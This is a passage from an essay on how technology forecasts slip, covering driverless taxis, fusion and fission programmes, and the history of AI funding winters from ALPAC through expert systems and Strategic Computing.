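| The same in ten major cities, over larger areas, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo operates in more than ten areas, but with dedicated cars |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Not reached |
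| Driverless taxis in a major city that stop anywhere | 2032 | Waymo has offered something close to this in San Francisco since 2024 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well and had been slightly too optimistic overall. That is plainly true of electric cars, but he may have been too pessimistic in his prediction for 2032. He accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years ahead of his date, but he doesn't count it because people help the cars remotely. He puts such cases in his own category, "hemming and hawing". If the service does count, the prediction fails even under Mullins's generous 30% rule, under which the earliest acceptable date would be late 2027.

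Readers have accused him of grading himself kindly. In calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter called his grading "rules lawyering" and pointed out that in 2024 Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles of testing per disengagement. Another, who claimed to have worked with such systems, replied that a disengagement means handing the car back to manual control and doesn't include remote advice. The critic partly conceded and said that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not be Level 4.

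*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the state regulator's figures for the third quarter of 2026, which make it possible to apply that test. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or about once in 25 rides. That is once every 206 miles, which takes at least ten hours to drive at city speeds of 15 to 20 miles per hour. Brooks had written in January that help was believed to come "every few miles". Unless the regulator's count leaves out a lot of advice given to moving cars, he was wrong by a wide margin, and the service passes his critic's test.

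An earlier Hacker News thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), contains a different complaint, that a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early. If the event never happens, the prediction stays correct, so a very cautious forecaster could get a perfect score without knowing anything. Other commenters answered that Brooks was contradicting powerful people who had named much earlier dates. That is a good defence of his taxi predictions, since he and the executives disagreed about the same events and he was much closer, but it doesn't show that his own dates were accurate.

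In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026, Brooks loosens one definition by letting taxis with remote helpers count towards the 50 cities. He also marks seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 as correct before their dates. One is the 50-city prediction, which he marks early because he can't see Waymo expanding fivefold in 2027. He is probably right, but scoring a forecast early means relying on another forecast. If he also applied the looser definition to the 2032 prediction, his best remaining defence would be that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

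### From a working car to a common one

The 2015 ride in Austin demonstrated a driverless car, but more than ten years later such cars are still not in wide use. The video telephone took decades to go from demonstration to wide use. Much of the delay for driverless cars comes from events that are rare for one car but routine for a fleet. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once every million miles. A prototype that drives 10,000 miles has about a 1% chance of encountering it, so engineers may never see it, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week will encounter it four times in that week, on average.

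The rarity of fatal crashes also makes safety slow to prove. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet with the same rate would have about a 5% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death, so a company would need about that many miles with no deaths to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer on this measure. Waymo's total reached 271.3 million miles only in June 2026. Injuries are more common, so evidence about them accumulates faster. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's own figures of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%.

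Rare events can still stop a service that performs well on average. Waymo began offering rides on freeways in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, then recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct the software, and began returning to freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that on 11 November the state banned Waymo from its freeways until the company could show that it had fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

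Nobody was hurt in the November construction-zone incidents, and the cars still run on ordinary streets. But twice within a year, a step that had seemed complete turned out not to be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other cases from the same twelve months in which cars passed school buses with their stop arms out, drove into flooded streets, or blocked traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks.

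Remote assistance lets a company operate before its software can handle every such case. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, which is far cheaper than a driver in every car. The agents advise the car but don't steer it. The fleet drove four million miles a week, so if California's rate of one stop per 206 miles held across the whole fleet, there would be around 2,800 stops a day, or one about every 36 minutes for each agent on duty.

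The arrangement works as long as the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a person to confirm. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that the staff fell behind and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help.

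Regulators may make remote help more expensive. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven operators, wants rules on where agents work, what qualifications they need and how much connection delay is allowed. All the companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on this.

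Expansion also happens city by city, because each place needs maps, depots, staff and permission. Mawakana said Waymo could sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, but it took much longer where a city or state had no rules for driverless taxis. A count of cities makes the service look more evenly spread than it is. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver. By those estimates, Waymo's three oldest markets have about 70% of its cars.

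Adding cars doesn't always increase rides, either. Hubbard found that Waymo's mileage in California rose 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while rides fell 3%, and that nearly 48% of the miles were driven without a passenger. The company may have been preparing new areas, or it may have had more cars than customers needed. Remote help increases with the miles driven, so empty miles also cost money.

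### Fusion

Researchers have worked since the 1950s to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan that, unusually, tied the date of a demonstration power plant to the budget. With as much funding as researchers could use effectively, the plant would operate around 1990. Smaller budgets would delay it to 1993, 1998 or 2005. The plan gave no date if funding stayed level, and people have since labelled that path "fusion never".

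In 1980 Congress endorsed a faster path by passing a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but it didn't provide the money. Inflation-adjusted spending fell during the 1980s, and by the end of the decade it was below even the plan's lowest path. In 1986 the government finished a large experimental machine in California that cost about $370 million, and closed it before it had run an experiment. Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third for 1996.

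The plan's dates of 1990 to 2005 depended on budgets that never came, so nobody can check their accuracy. The country roughly followed only one of the plan's paths, level funding or less, and it produced no power plant, as predicted. Supporters of fusion often cite the plan as proof that money was the bottleneck, but the dates show what the planners believed, and those planners wanted larger budgets.

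Projects that did receive their money are a better test. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton was meant to produce about as much fusion power as was used to heat its fuel. It opened in 1982 and at its best, in 1994, produced a little over a quarter of that. The Joint European Torus in England reached about two thirds in 1997. During the 1980s physicists had found that the hot gas, or plasma, lost heat faster as they heated it more strongly, so machines had to be larger than they had hoped.

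The National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion facility in California, also had the money to complete its main machine. Its managers set 2012 as the target date for producing more fusion energy than the lasers delivered, and they succeeded ten years late, in December 2022. The shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. The facility's main purpose is weapons research, and it was never designed as a power plant.

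ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, is a test of engineering. It should produce ten times the power that heats its plasma, though no electricity. Its members have spent tens of billions of euros on it, and its start date has still moved:

| Schedule set in | Start of operation | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

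After 18 years, the start was as far away as it had been at the beginning. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the machine due to start in 2034 will be more complete than the one planned for 2025. But the full-power experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power plant would use, also slipped, from 2027 in the 2010 schedule to 2039. The causes included parts that did not fit together and cracks in cooling pipes, which needed long repairs, as well as the pandemic and an arrangement under which the members supply parts from their own industries.

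A lack of funding therefore explains part of the delay, especially in the United States, where it closed machines and postponed their successors. But the funded projects were also late, often by ten years or more, so the 1976 dates would probably have slipped even with full budgets, though it is impossible to say how far. More money might have let researchers try several designs at once, the backup route in the arithmetic above.

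Private companies have since tried to build fusion reactors and set their own deadlines. In 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin said it could have a prototype in five years and a usable reactor in ten. It met neither deadline. The American company Helion missed its 2024 target for demonstrating net electricity, and has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned to finish its test reactor in 2025 and by late 2024 expected net energy in 2027. Its delay was short, and it had already shown in 2021 that a new kind of superconducting magnet could reach the strength its smaller design requires. A power plant would also need materials that can withstand years of neutron bombardment and a way to breed its own tritium, which nobody has done at the necessary scale.

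### Nuclear fission

Nuclear fission, which splits heavy nuclei, had no comparable scientific obstacle, since commercial reactors were running by the late 1950s, but official forecasts of its growth could still be badly wrong. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in the United States by 1980, slightly below the actual figure of around 50. Then utilities ordered dozens of reactors, and in 1967 the commission raised its 1980 forecast to between 120 and 170 gigawatts. This was about three times the actual figure, even though the commission had more data and was looking less far ahead.

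By the early 1970s the commission expected the country to have around 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104 that year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's global forecasts were too high by a similar factor. In the mid-1970s it expected more than 3,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, when the actual figure was about 350.

Weak demand accounts for a large part of the American shortfall in reactors. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year before 1973. At that rate it would have grown sixfold by 2000, but it only doubled, so the country needed about a third of the electricity that the old trend implied. If reactors had kept their expected share of that smaller market, there would have been about 330. The actual number was about a third of that because utilities chose other power stations. This split between the two causes is rough, because expensive reactors raised electricity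 prices in some places and so reduced demand.

Construction cost was the main reason for choosing other power sources over nuclear. On average, 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their estimates. Builders scaled up quickly to much larger designs, often began work before the drawings were complete, and paid high interest while construction dragged on. Regulators added to the cost by changing safety requirements during construction, which forced builders to redo finished work.

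The effects of regulation on nuclear power are hard to separate from those of poor management. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought many new rules, but utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, so the accident can't have started the decline. France also regulated its reactors, but it built more than fifty in about two decades by having one state utility repeat a few standard designs. Recent projects suggest that stable rules alone would not be enough. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had a licence for the whole design before the main construction began, but they opened about seven years late at more than twice the expected cost.

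### Receding dates and unfinished lists

A forecast date that moves later may be a sign of a bottleneck. The rate of slippage is the number of years the date has moved later divided by the number of years that have passed. A rate of 0 means the date has held, and a rate of 1 means it moves a year later every year. ITER's start date slipped at a rate of 1 from 2006 to 2024. Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine moved about fifteen years later in eleven years, a rate of about 1.4. In surveys of AI researchers, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved fourteen years earlier between 2016 and 2023, a rate of −2.

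A score near 1 doesn't prove that a technology is stuck. A forecaster waiting for a single unpredictable discovery may reasonably keep naming a date twenty years ahead. The National Ignition Facility reached its goal after years of missed targets. The dates may also come from the wrong company. Tesla's chief executive kept promising full autonomy within a year or two while Waymo was building a working service, so anyone who tracked only Tesla's promises would have missed Waymo's progress.

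A forecast's date is easier to judge against a list of the steps that remain. For driverless taxis, that list has shortened since 2018. Companies have carried paying passengers without a driver, served airports and operated across whole metropolitan areas. In January 2026, Brooks noted that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company was opening in Denver by September. In November, however, freeway driving returned to the list of remaining steps.

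Fusion researchers have developed stronger magnets and achieved a laser shot that released more energy than it received, but they still haven't solved the problems of tritium supply and durable materials, which were already known in 1976. In fission, new safety rules and design changes added tasks to reactors already under construction. A count of finished steps would have looked encouraging even as the work left on each reactor increased.

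## The AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s

A technology can also stall because its funders stop paying for it. Histories of AI usually describe two periods when this happened, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in 1987. Funders had already cut support for machine translation in the 1960s.

AI research needed expensive computers and had few products to sell, so it depended on a handful of government offices, which made its funding easy to cut. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh describes this dependence in his column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, December 2023). In the 1960s the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, without competitive review or any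 commitment to deliver particular results.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In 1954 researchers from IBM and Georgetown University showed the press a program that translated Russian into English. It handled 49 selected sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*. US agencies that wanted to read Soviet documents then funded translation research for about a decade. By 1964 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA doubted that the research was making progress and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine it. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

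Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, examines the committee's November 1966 report in detail. ALPAC's members accepted two reasons for funding research in this area: it might be good science relevant to an agency's work, or it might soon save money or improve a service. They judged machine translation only by the second.

Machine translation had to compete with human translators, who were plentiful. One government service had 4,000 of them under contract and used about 300 a month. Raw machine output also took about twice as long to read as a good human translation, so its cost rose with every reader. ALPAC calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Paying people to correct the output didn't help, because the US Air Force took 109 days to produce corrected machine translations, while outside translators could deliver in 65. The committee concluded that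 there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor but finds faults in the ALPAC report. The committee printed samples from four current systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones read better. But the 1954 program had been built for those sentences, while the newer systems were translating unprepared text, and two of them were still prototypes. When 22 translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the main report quoted at length from a translator who disliked it. The committee also considered only the US government's need for Russian translations, and ignored commercial users and other languages.

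ALPAC's best-known figure, $20 million spent on machine translation over ten years, is probably too high. It included conferences, linguistic research with little connection to translation, and military grants that paid largely for computer equipment. Hutchins estimates that the United States spent $12 million to $13 million on machine translation itself.

The ALPAC report ended large-scale US funding for some twenty years, but the decline had already begun. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had finished in 1962, Georgetown had received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. A few groups continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) describes how researchers elsewhere turned to systems that needed human help and to tools for translators. One prototype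 ALPAC had sampled was a forerunner of Systran, which the US Air Force began using in 1970. ALPAC was right that machines would not soon replace translators, but it was wrong about the prospects for useful machine translation if "useful" includes a rough translation that tells a reader whether a document matters.

ALPAC still recommended government money for translators' aids, and its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, asked for large-scale support for computational linguistics. He warned that experiments with miniature models of language had been seriously deceptive. In the next decade, critics of AI made the same complaint about other demonstrations.

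### The perceptron

The next setback affected one AI method, the perceptron. Frank Rosenblatt developed it with money from the US Navy. It was a simple artificial neural network that learned from examples. It multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and output "yes" if the sum exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt predicted that perceptrons might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages.

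In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not do some very simple things. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the answer should be "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. The network has to satisfy four conditions:

- both inputs off, answer "no": 0 ≤ *t*
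- only the first on, answer "yes": *w*₁ > *t*
- only the second on, answer "yes": *w*₂ > *t*
- both on, answer "no": *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so the sum must be greater than *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, however long the network trains.

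Researchers knew in 1969 that a network with a second layer can easily compute "exclusive or", but they lacked a way to train one. According to Wikipedia, money for neural networks was hard to find through the 1970s and early 1980s. The proof was correct but applied only to single-layer networks, and many people took it as evidence against neural networks in general. Minsky was also a leader of the rival approach, in which programs manipulate symbols by logical rules, so the decline of the perceptron was partly a victory for one group of AI researchers over another.

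### Military money in the United States

During the Vietnam War, many members of Congress thought that the military had too much influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Defense Department to fund only research directly connected to a military function, though Haigh dates the rule to 1973. According to Wikipedia, money for AI projects became scarce only by 1974, so if the rule took effect in 1969, ARPA was slow to apply it to AI.

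The rule ended military support for many kinds of basic research and wasn't aimed at AI. But AI laboratories had depended on ARPA grants with few conditions, and they now had to show that their work would soon produce something the armed forces could use. An internal DARPA study concluded that most of their work would not do so.

DARPA's managers had also lost patience with some researchers. The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted by Wikipedia, blamed "a web of increasing exaggeration". In his account, researchers had promised too much in their first proposals, delivered less, and then felt unable to promise less in the next. He recalled hearing that DARPA meant to teach some of them a lesson by cutting their $2 million-a-year contracts to almost nothing.

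The best-known quarrel was over speech recognition. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme to recognise spoken sentences from a limited vocabulary in close to real time. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built Harpy, the system that came closest to the goals. Harpy worked largely because its designers had stored the sentences speakers might say, so it understood English only when the words came in an expected order. DARPA's managers had hoped for a system that could take orders from a pilot, and believed the researchers had promised one. They felt cheated and, according to Wikipedia, in 1974 they cancelled a contract worth three million dollars a year.

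That date fits badly with the rest of the story, since the teams demonstrated their systems at the end of the programme in 1976. DARPA may have refused to fund a successor instead of stopping the original work. Either way, the two sides judged Harpy by different goals. It did well on the limited vocabulary set out in the written goals but fell short of the unwritten goal of a cockpit that obeyed the pilot.

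### The Lighthill report

In Britain, AI research depended on funding from the Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more applications. The group at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had founded the country's oldest AI laboratory, wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent opinion.

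Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies from four other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973). He divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to feed ideas to both. He included in it most programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, such as programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks.

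Lighthill thought that automation (A) and brain modelling (C) had made respectable though disappointing progress, and that the work meant to connect them (B) had largely failed. He argued that without this connection there was no single field of AI to fund. He thought automation belonged with engineering and brain modelling with biology, and that each would do better there.

Lighthill gave one general reason for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine a set of facts or moves grows much faster than the set itself. In a typical chess position a player has about 35 legal moves, so looking *n* moves ahead, counting each player's turn separately, produces about 35 to the power *n* lines of play. That is 1.5 million at four moves and more than two trillion at eight. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two moves further. Lighthill concluded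 that the explosion cancelled most of the benefit of faster machines. He also concluded that programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, which to him meant that the intelligence came from the people.

John McCarthy, who led Stanford's AI laboratory, disagreed with Lighthill in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* (1974). He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. One such method in chess skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. At best, it lets the same computer look twice as many moves ahead. This delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it, so McCarthy and Lighthill could both be right. Their disagreement was about whether such methods would keep improving.

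McCarthy's larger objection was that the three categories left out the main subject of AI, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is a person or a machine. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland made the same point by letting B stand for "basic research". Michie compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which people use to test aerodynamics. He wrote that the link between aircraft and birds is aerodynamics, not the wind tunnel.

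Michie also attacked Lighthill's methods. The report's list of about fifty names included leading Americans such as Minsky and McCarthy, but Lighthill had only read their papers and not asked for their opinions, although the United States supported at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that Lighthill billed the council for 39 days of work. Agar also thinks that Lighthill must have based his three categories on a picture that Michie himself had drawn in the 1960s, which showed the field as two masses joined by a doubtful bridge.

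Lighthill's critics conceded a good deal. Sutherland wrote that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that a sudden grant of a million pounds would be wasted. McCarthy complained of researchers who made a computer do something new without explaining how it worked, and of colleagues whose general theories had led them to publish predictions with dates. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill and thought people should forget the label "artificial intelligence".

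Accounts differ on how independent Lighthill's report was. Agar shows that the research council gave him a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite strong and mentions the council's worries about cost. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. But Agar also argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was tied to practical problems. He might well have reached the same verdict without the steer.

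Wikipedia describes the result as the complete dismantling of British AI research, though it names Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex as places where it continued. An introduction to the republished report describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until the government began funding AI again in 1983 through its Alvey programme. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by allowing the university to move Michie aside.

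Lighthill also forecast the next 25 years, to about 1997. He expected AI to split into specialities, each attached to its own field of application, and general-purpose robots to lose prestige and then funding. Much of this happened, but he was writing for a funding body whose decisions, as he knew, would strongly influence the field's future in Britain. Such a forecast is partly self-fulfilling, so its success is weak evidence of insight. He also reported that nobody should expect general, self-organising systems with large stores of knowledge before 2000. That forecast is stronger evidence, because it contradicted scientists who had written to him promising machines with all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s.

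### The expert-systems boom

When funding returned, it went to expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to one narrow subject. Designers stored the rules, such as "if the customer orders this disk drive, add that cable", separately from the program that applied them.

The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It worked out which parts each customer's computer needed, and its first version had 480 rules. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh reports DEC's claim that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Wikipedia gives $40 million as the total saving over six years.

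Other companies wanted the same thing. *Implications for AI Research* (Ted Senator, 2026) puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985. Start-ups such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold "shells", expert systems without the rules, which customers were meant to supply themselves.

Fear of Japan led other governments to invest in AI too. In 1981 the Japanese trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project and, according to Wikipedia, set aside $850 million for it. The project aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded three AI companies, campaigned for an American response on the scale of the space shuttle. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and by 1985 had spent $100 million on 92 projects. Britain's Alvey programme had £350 million for information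 technology, including AI.

### The warning of 1984

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a session called "The Dark Ages of AI" at its annual meeting. Minsky and Roger Schank, a language researcher at Yale, warned businesses that enthusiasm was out of control. They described a chain reaction in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, funders would then make severe cuts, and serious research would end.

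Drew McDermott, also of Yale and not the designer of XCON, introduced the session by imagining the worst that could happen within five years. He said that some people called this scenario the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade events were unfolding just as McDermott had described. A closer comparison shows a mixed result:

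| McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles don't work | DARPA dropped its driverless land vehicle at the end of 1987 and later redirected its computing research |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government gives up on computing | The project missed its main goals and ended in 1992, but the government went on funding computer research |
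| Every start-up fails | Most companies selling Lisp machines or software had failed by the early 1990s, but several expert-system companies lasted into the late 1990s or beyond |
| Texas Instruments and other large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments left the field |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Funding fell sharply, but DARPA's work on speech went on |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did, and some still avoided the term "AI" in the mid-2000s |

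McDermott called the scenario unlikely, so it wasn't a dated forecast in the sense used here. He named the weak points correctly, but the losses were less complete than he imagined and some came later. The chain reaction Minsky and Schank described was also a poor account of what happened first, because the earliest large collapse, in 1987, came from competition in computer hardware.

### Lisp machines and the cost of upkeep

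American researchers wrote most of their AI programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, and Texas Instruments and Xerox offered their own. Sun and Apollo were selling general-purpose workstations to a far larger market, and the revenue paid for faster improvement. Other companies wrote versions of Lisp for these machines, and by 1987 some desktop computers were as powerful as the specialised ones. According to Wikipedia, the Lisp machine industry, worth half a billion dollars, disappeared within a year.

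The customers hadn't necessarily given up on AI, since they could now run the same programs more cheaply. 1987 would have looked much worse to an investor in Symbolics than to a Lisp user.

Expert systems declined more slowly and for different reasons. They gave unreliable answers when a case fell outside their rules, and they couldn't learn, so somebody had to rewrite the rules whenever the business changed. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. Assuming a round $100,000 per person, that cost about $6 million a year. There are two versions of the savings figure for XCON, the most famous success of the boom, and its companion. If they saved $40 million a year, the savings far exceeded the maintenance cost. If they saved $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year, the savings barely covered it.

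Few other companies could hire such a team. The shells also sold poorly, because gathering the knowledge was the main expense and customers wanted systems that already contained it. Ted Senator adds that many expert systems automated only a small part of a job. A program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time, since diagnosis takes up little of their day.

*Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline that described the American AI industry's troubles as "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks". The industry shrank but survived. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of Strategic Computing, mentions a US government estimate that the world market for AI systems was about $900 million in 1994. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $1 billion of 1985, because companies spent much of the earlier sum on their own AI departments.

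### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

DARPA's planners assumed that AI methods were ready and needed only faster computers. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA's Strategic Computing program was meant to produce systems with 30,000 rules that applied 12,000 a second, and to use them in a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a system for managing battles.

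The hardware arrived, but the expert systems didn't grow to match it, because the bottleneck was writing rules, which faster chips didn't speed up. The 475 rules in Mycin, an expert system for diagnosing blood infections, had taken twenty person-years to write. At that rate, 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. Large sets of rules also interact in ways that the people writing them can't foresee.

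In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took over the DARPA office that ran the Strategic Computing Initiative. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and ended the contracts of IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, which were supposed to supply the initiative's other projects with general-purpose expert systems. Wikipedia describes his cuts to AI as deep and brutal. Haigh gives the Reagan administration's budget cuts as a second cause of the lost funding. DARPA's leaders then turned to high-performance computing, where they could measure gains in calculations per second.

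DART, a small part of Strategic Computing, was a program for planning military transport that went into use for the Gulf War of 1990 to 1991. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, said that within months it had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the claim depends on how wasteful the earlier planning had been. Even so, Strategic Computing, which people remember as a failure, may have been a good investment.

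The Fifth Generation differs because nobody cut it short. The Japanese government funded it for about ten years, but its researchers didn't produce computers that could converse, translate or interpret pictures as planned. *ARPA and SCI* notes that many people at the time doubted that it threatened anyone, since much of the project was meant to solve problems with handling Japanese text. Like the fusion machines that received their full budgets, it shows that steady funding doesn't guarantee the planned result.

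### What kept improving

Research in several areas advanced while money was short. In 1974, at the start of the first winter, Paul Werbos's doctoral thesis described back-propagation, the missing method for training neural networks with more than one layer. It works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published convincing demonstrations in 1986. Neural-network researchers kept working through the second winter, often giving their work names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

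Speech recognition also did well, although it had caused DARPA's worst quarrel. Researchers turned to statistical methods that use recordings to learn which sounds and words tend to follow one another. Wikipedia traces later commercial systems partly to the Carnegie Mellon work and puts the market for them at $4 billion by 2001. Strategic Computing supported speech research while its expert systems were failing.

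Computer chess improved almost without pause. In 1972 the best programs played about as well as a decent English club player. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that a program would beat the chess master David Levy by 1978. A machine reached master strength in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. McCarthy had thought that master-level play would probably need programs that recognised patterns as people do, but the machines that succeeded relied mainly on searching more positions, using special chips and better ways to skip useless moves. Lighthill had expected the combinatorial explosion to cancel the gains from faster computers, but looking a few moves further ahead helped much more than he thought.

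US agencies gave up most research on machine translation, and DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, though later driverless cars built on a related project at Carnegie Mellon. Funding for the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out in the 1970s. Peter Hart, one of the project's leaders, moved to expert systems and co-founded a company in 1983, in time for the boom.

Expert systems survived mostly inside other products. Oracle, for example, built rule-processing into its databases. Anyone who measured progress by the fortunes of AI companies would have missed this, as well as the work on neural networks and speech. Haigh's next column in Communications of the ACM, *Between the Booms*, argues that AI became more interesting after people stopped caring about it.

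### Why the money went

Participants most often blame the AI winters on broken promises, but people oversold most of computing in those years. By 1973 the early forecasts of Simon and Minsky were failing or looked certain to fail, and Moravec and Ted Senator both blame exaggeration for the cuts that followed. However, Haigh points out that equally optimistic forecasts about graphics, databases and communication by computer eventually came true. He compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many experts thought impractical, and university researchers founded companies to sell both. Oracle, which sold relational databases, became one of the world's most successful businesses, while the sellers of expert-system shells faded. Exaggeration was therefore most dangerous when the product also disappointed its users.

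The products disappointed because of real technical limits. In the 1970s mathematicians showed that many problems AI researchers cared about belong to a class with no known method that stays fast as the problem grows. Expert systems had a separate problem, the difficulty of acquiring knowledge. These limits explain the poor results but not the timing of the cuts. McCarthy was right that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and ARPA had still funded them generously.

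Changes in what funders wanted better explain the timing. The Mansfield Amendment made DARPA ask for military results, regardless of the state of AI, and Schwartz's arrival in 1987 changed the agency's priorities again. This explanation works well for the United States in the 1970s, but not for ALPAC, which reported three years before the amendment, or for Britain, where a civilian council paid for the research.

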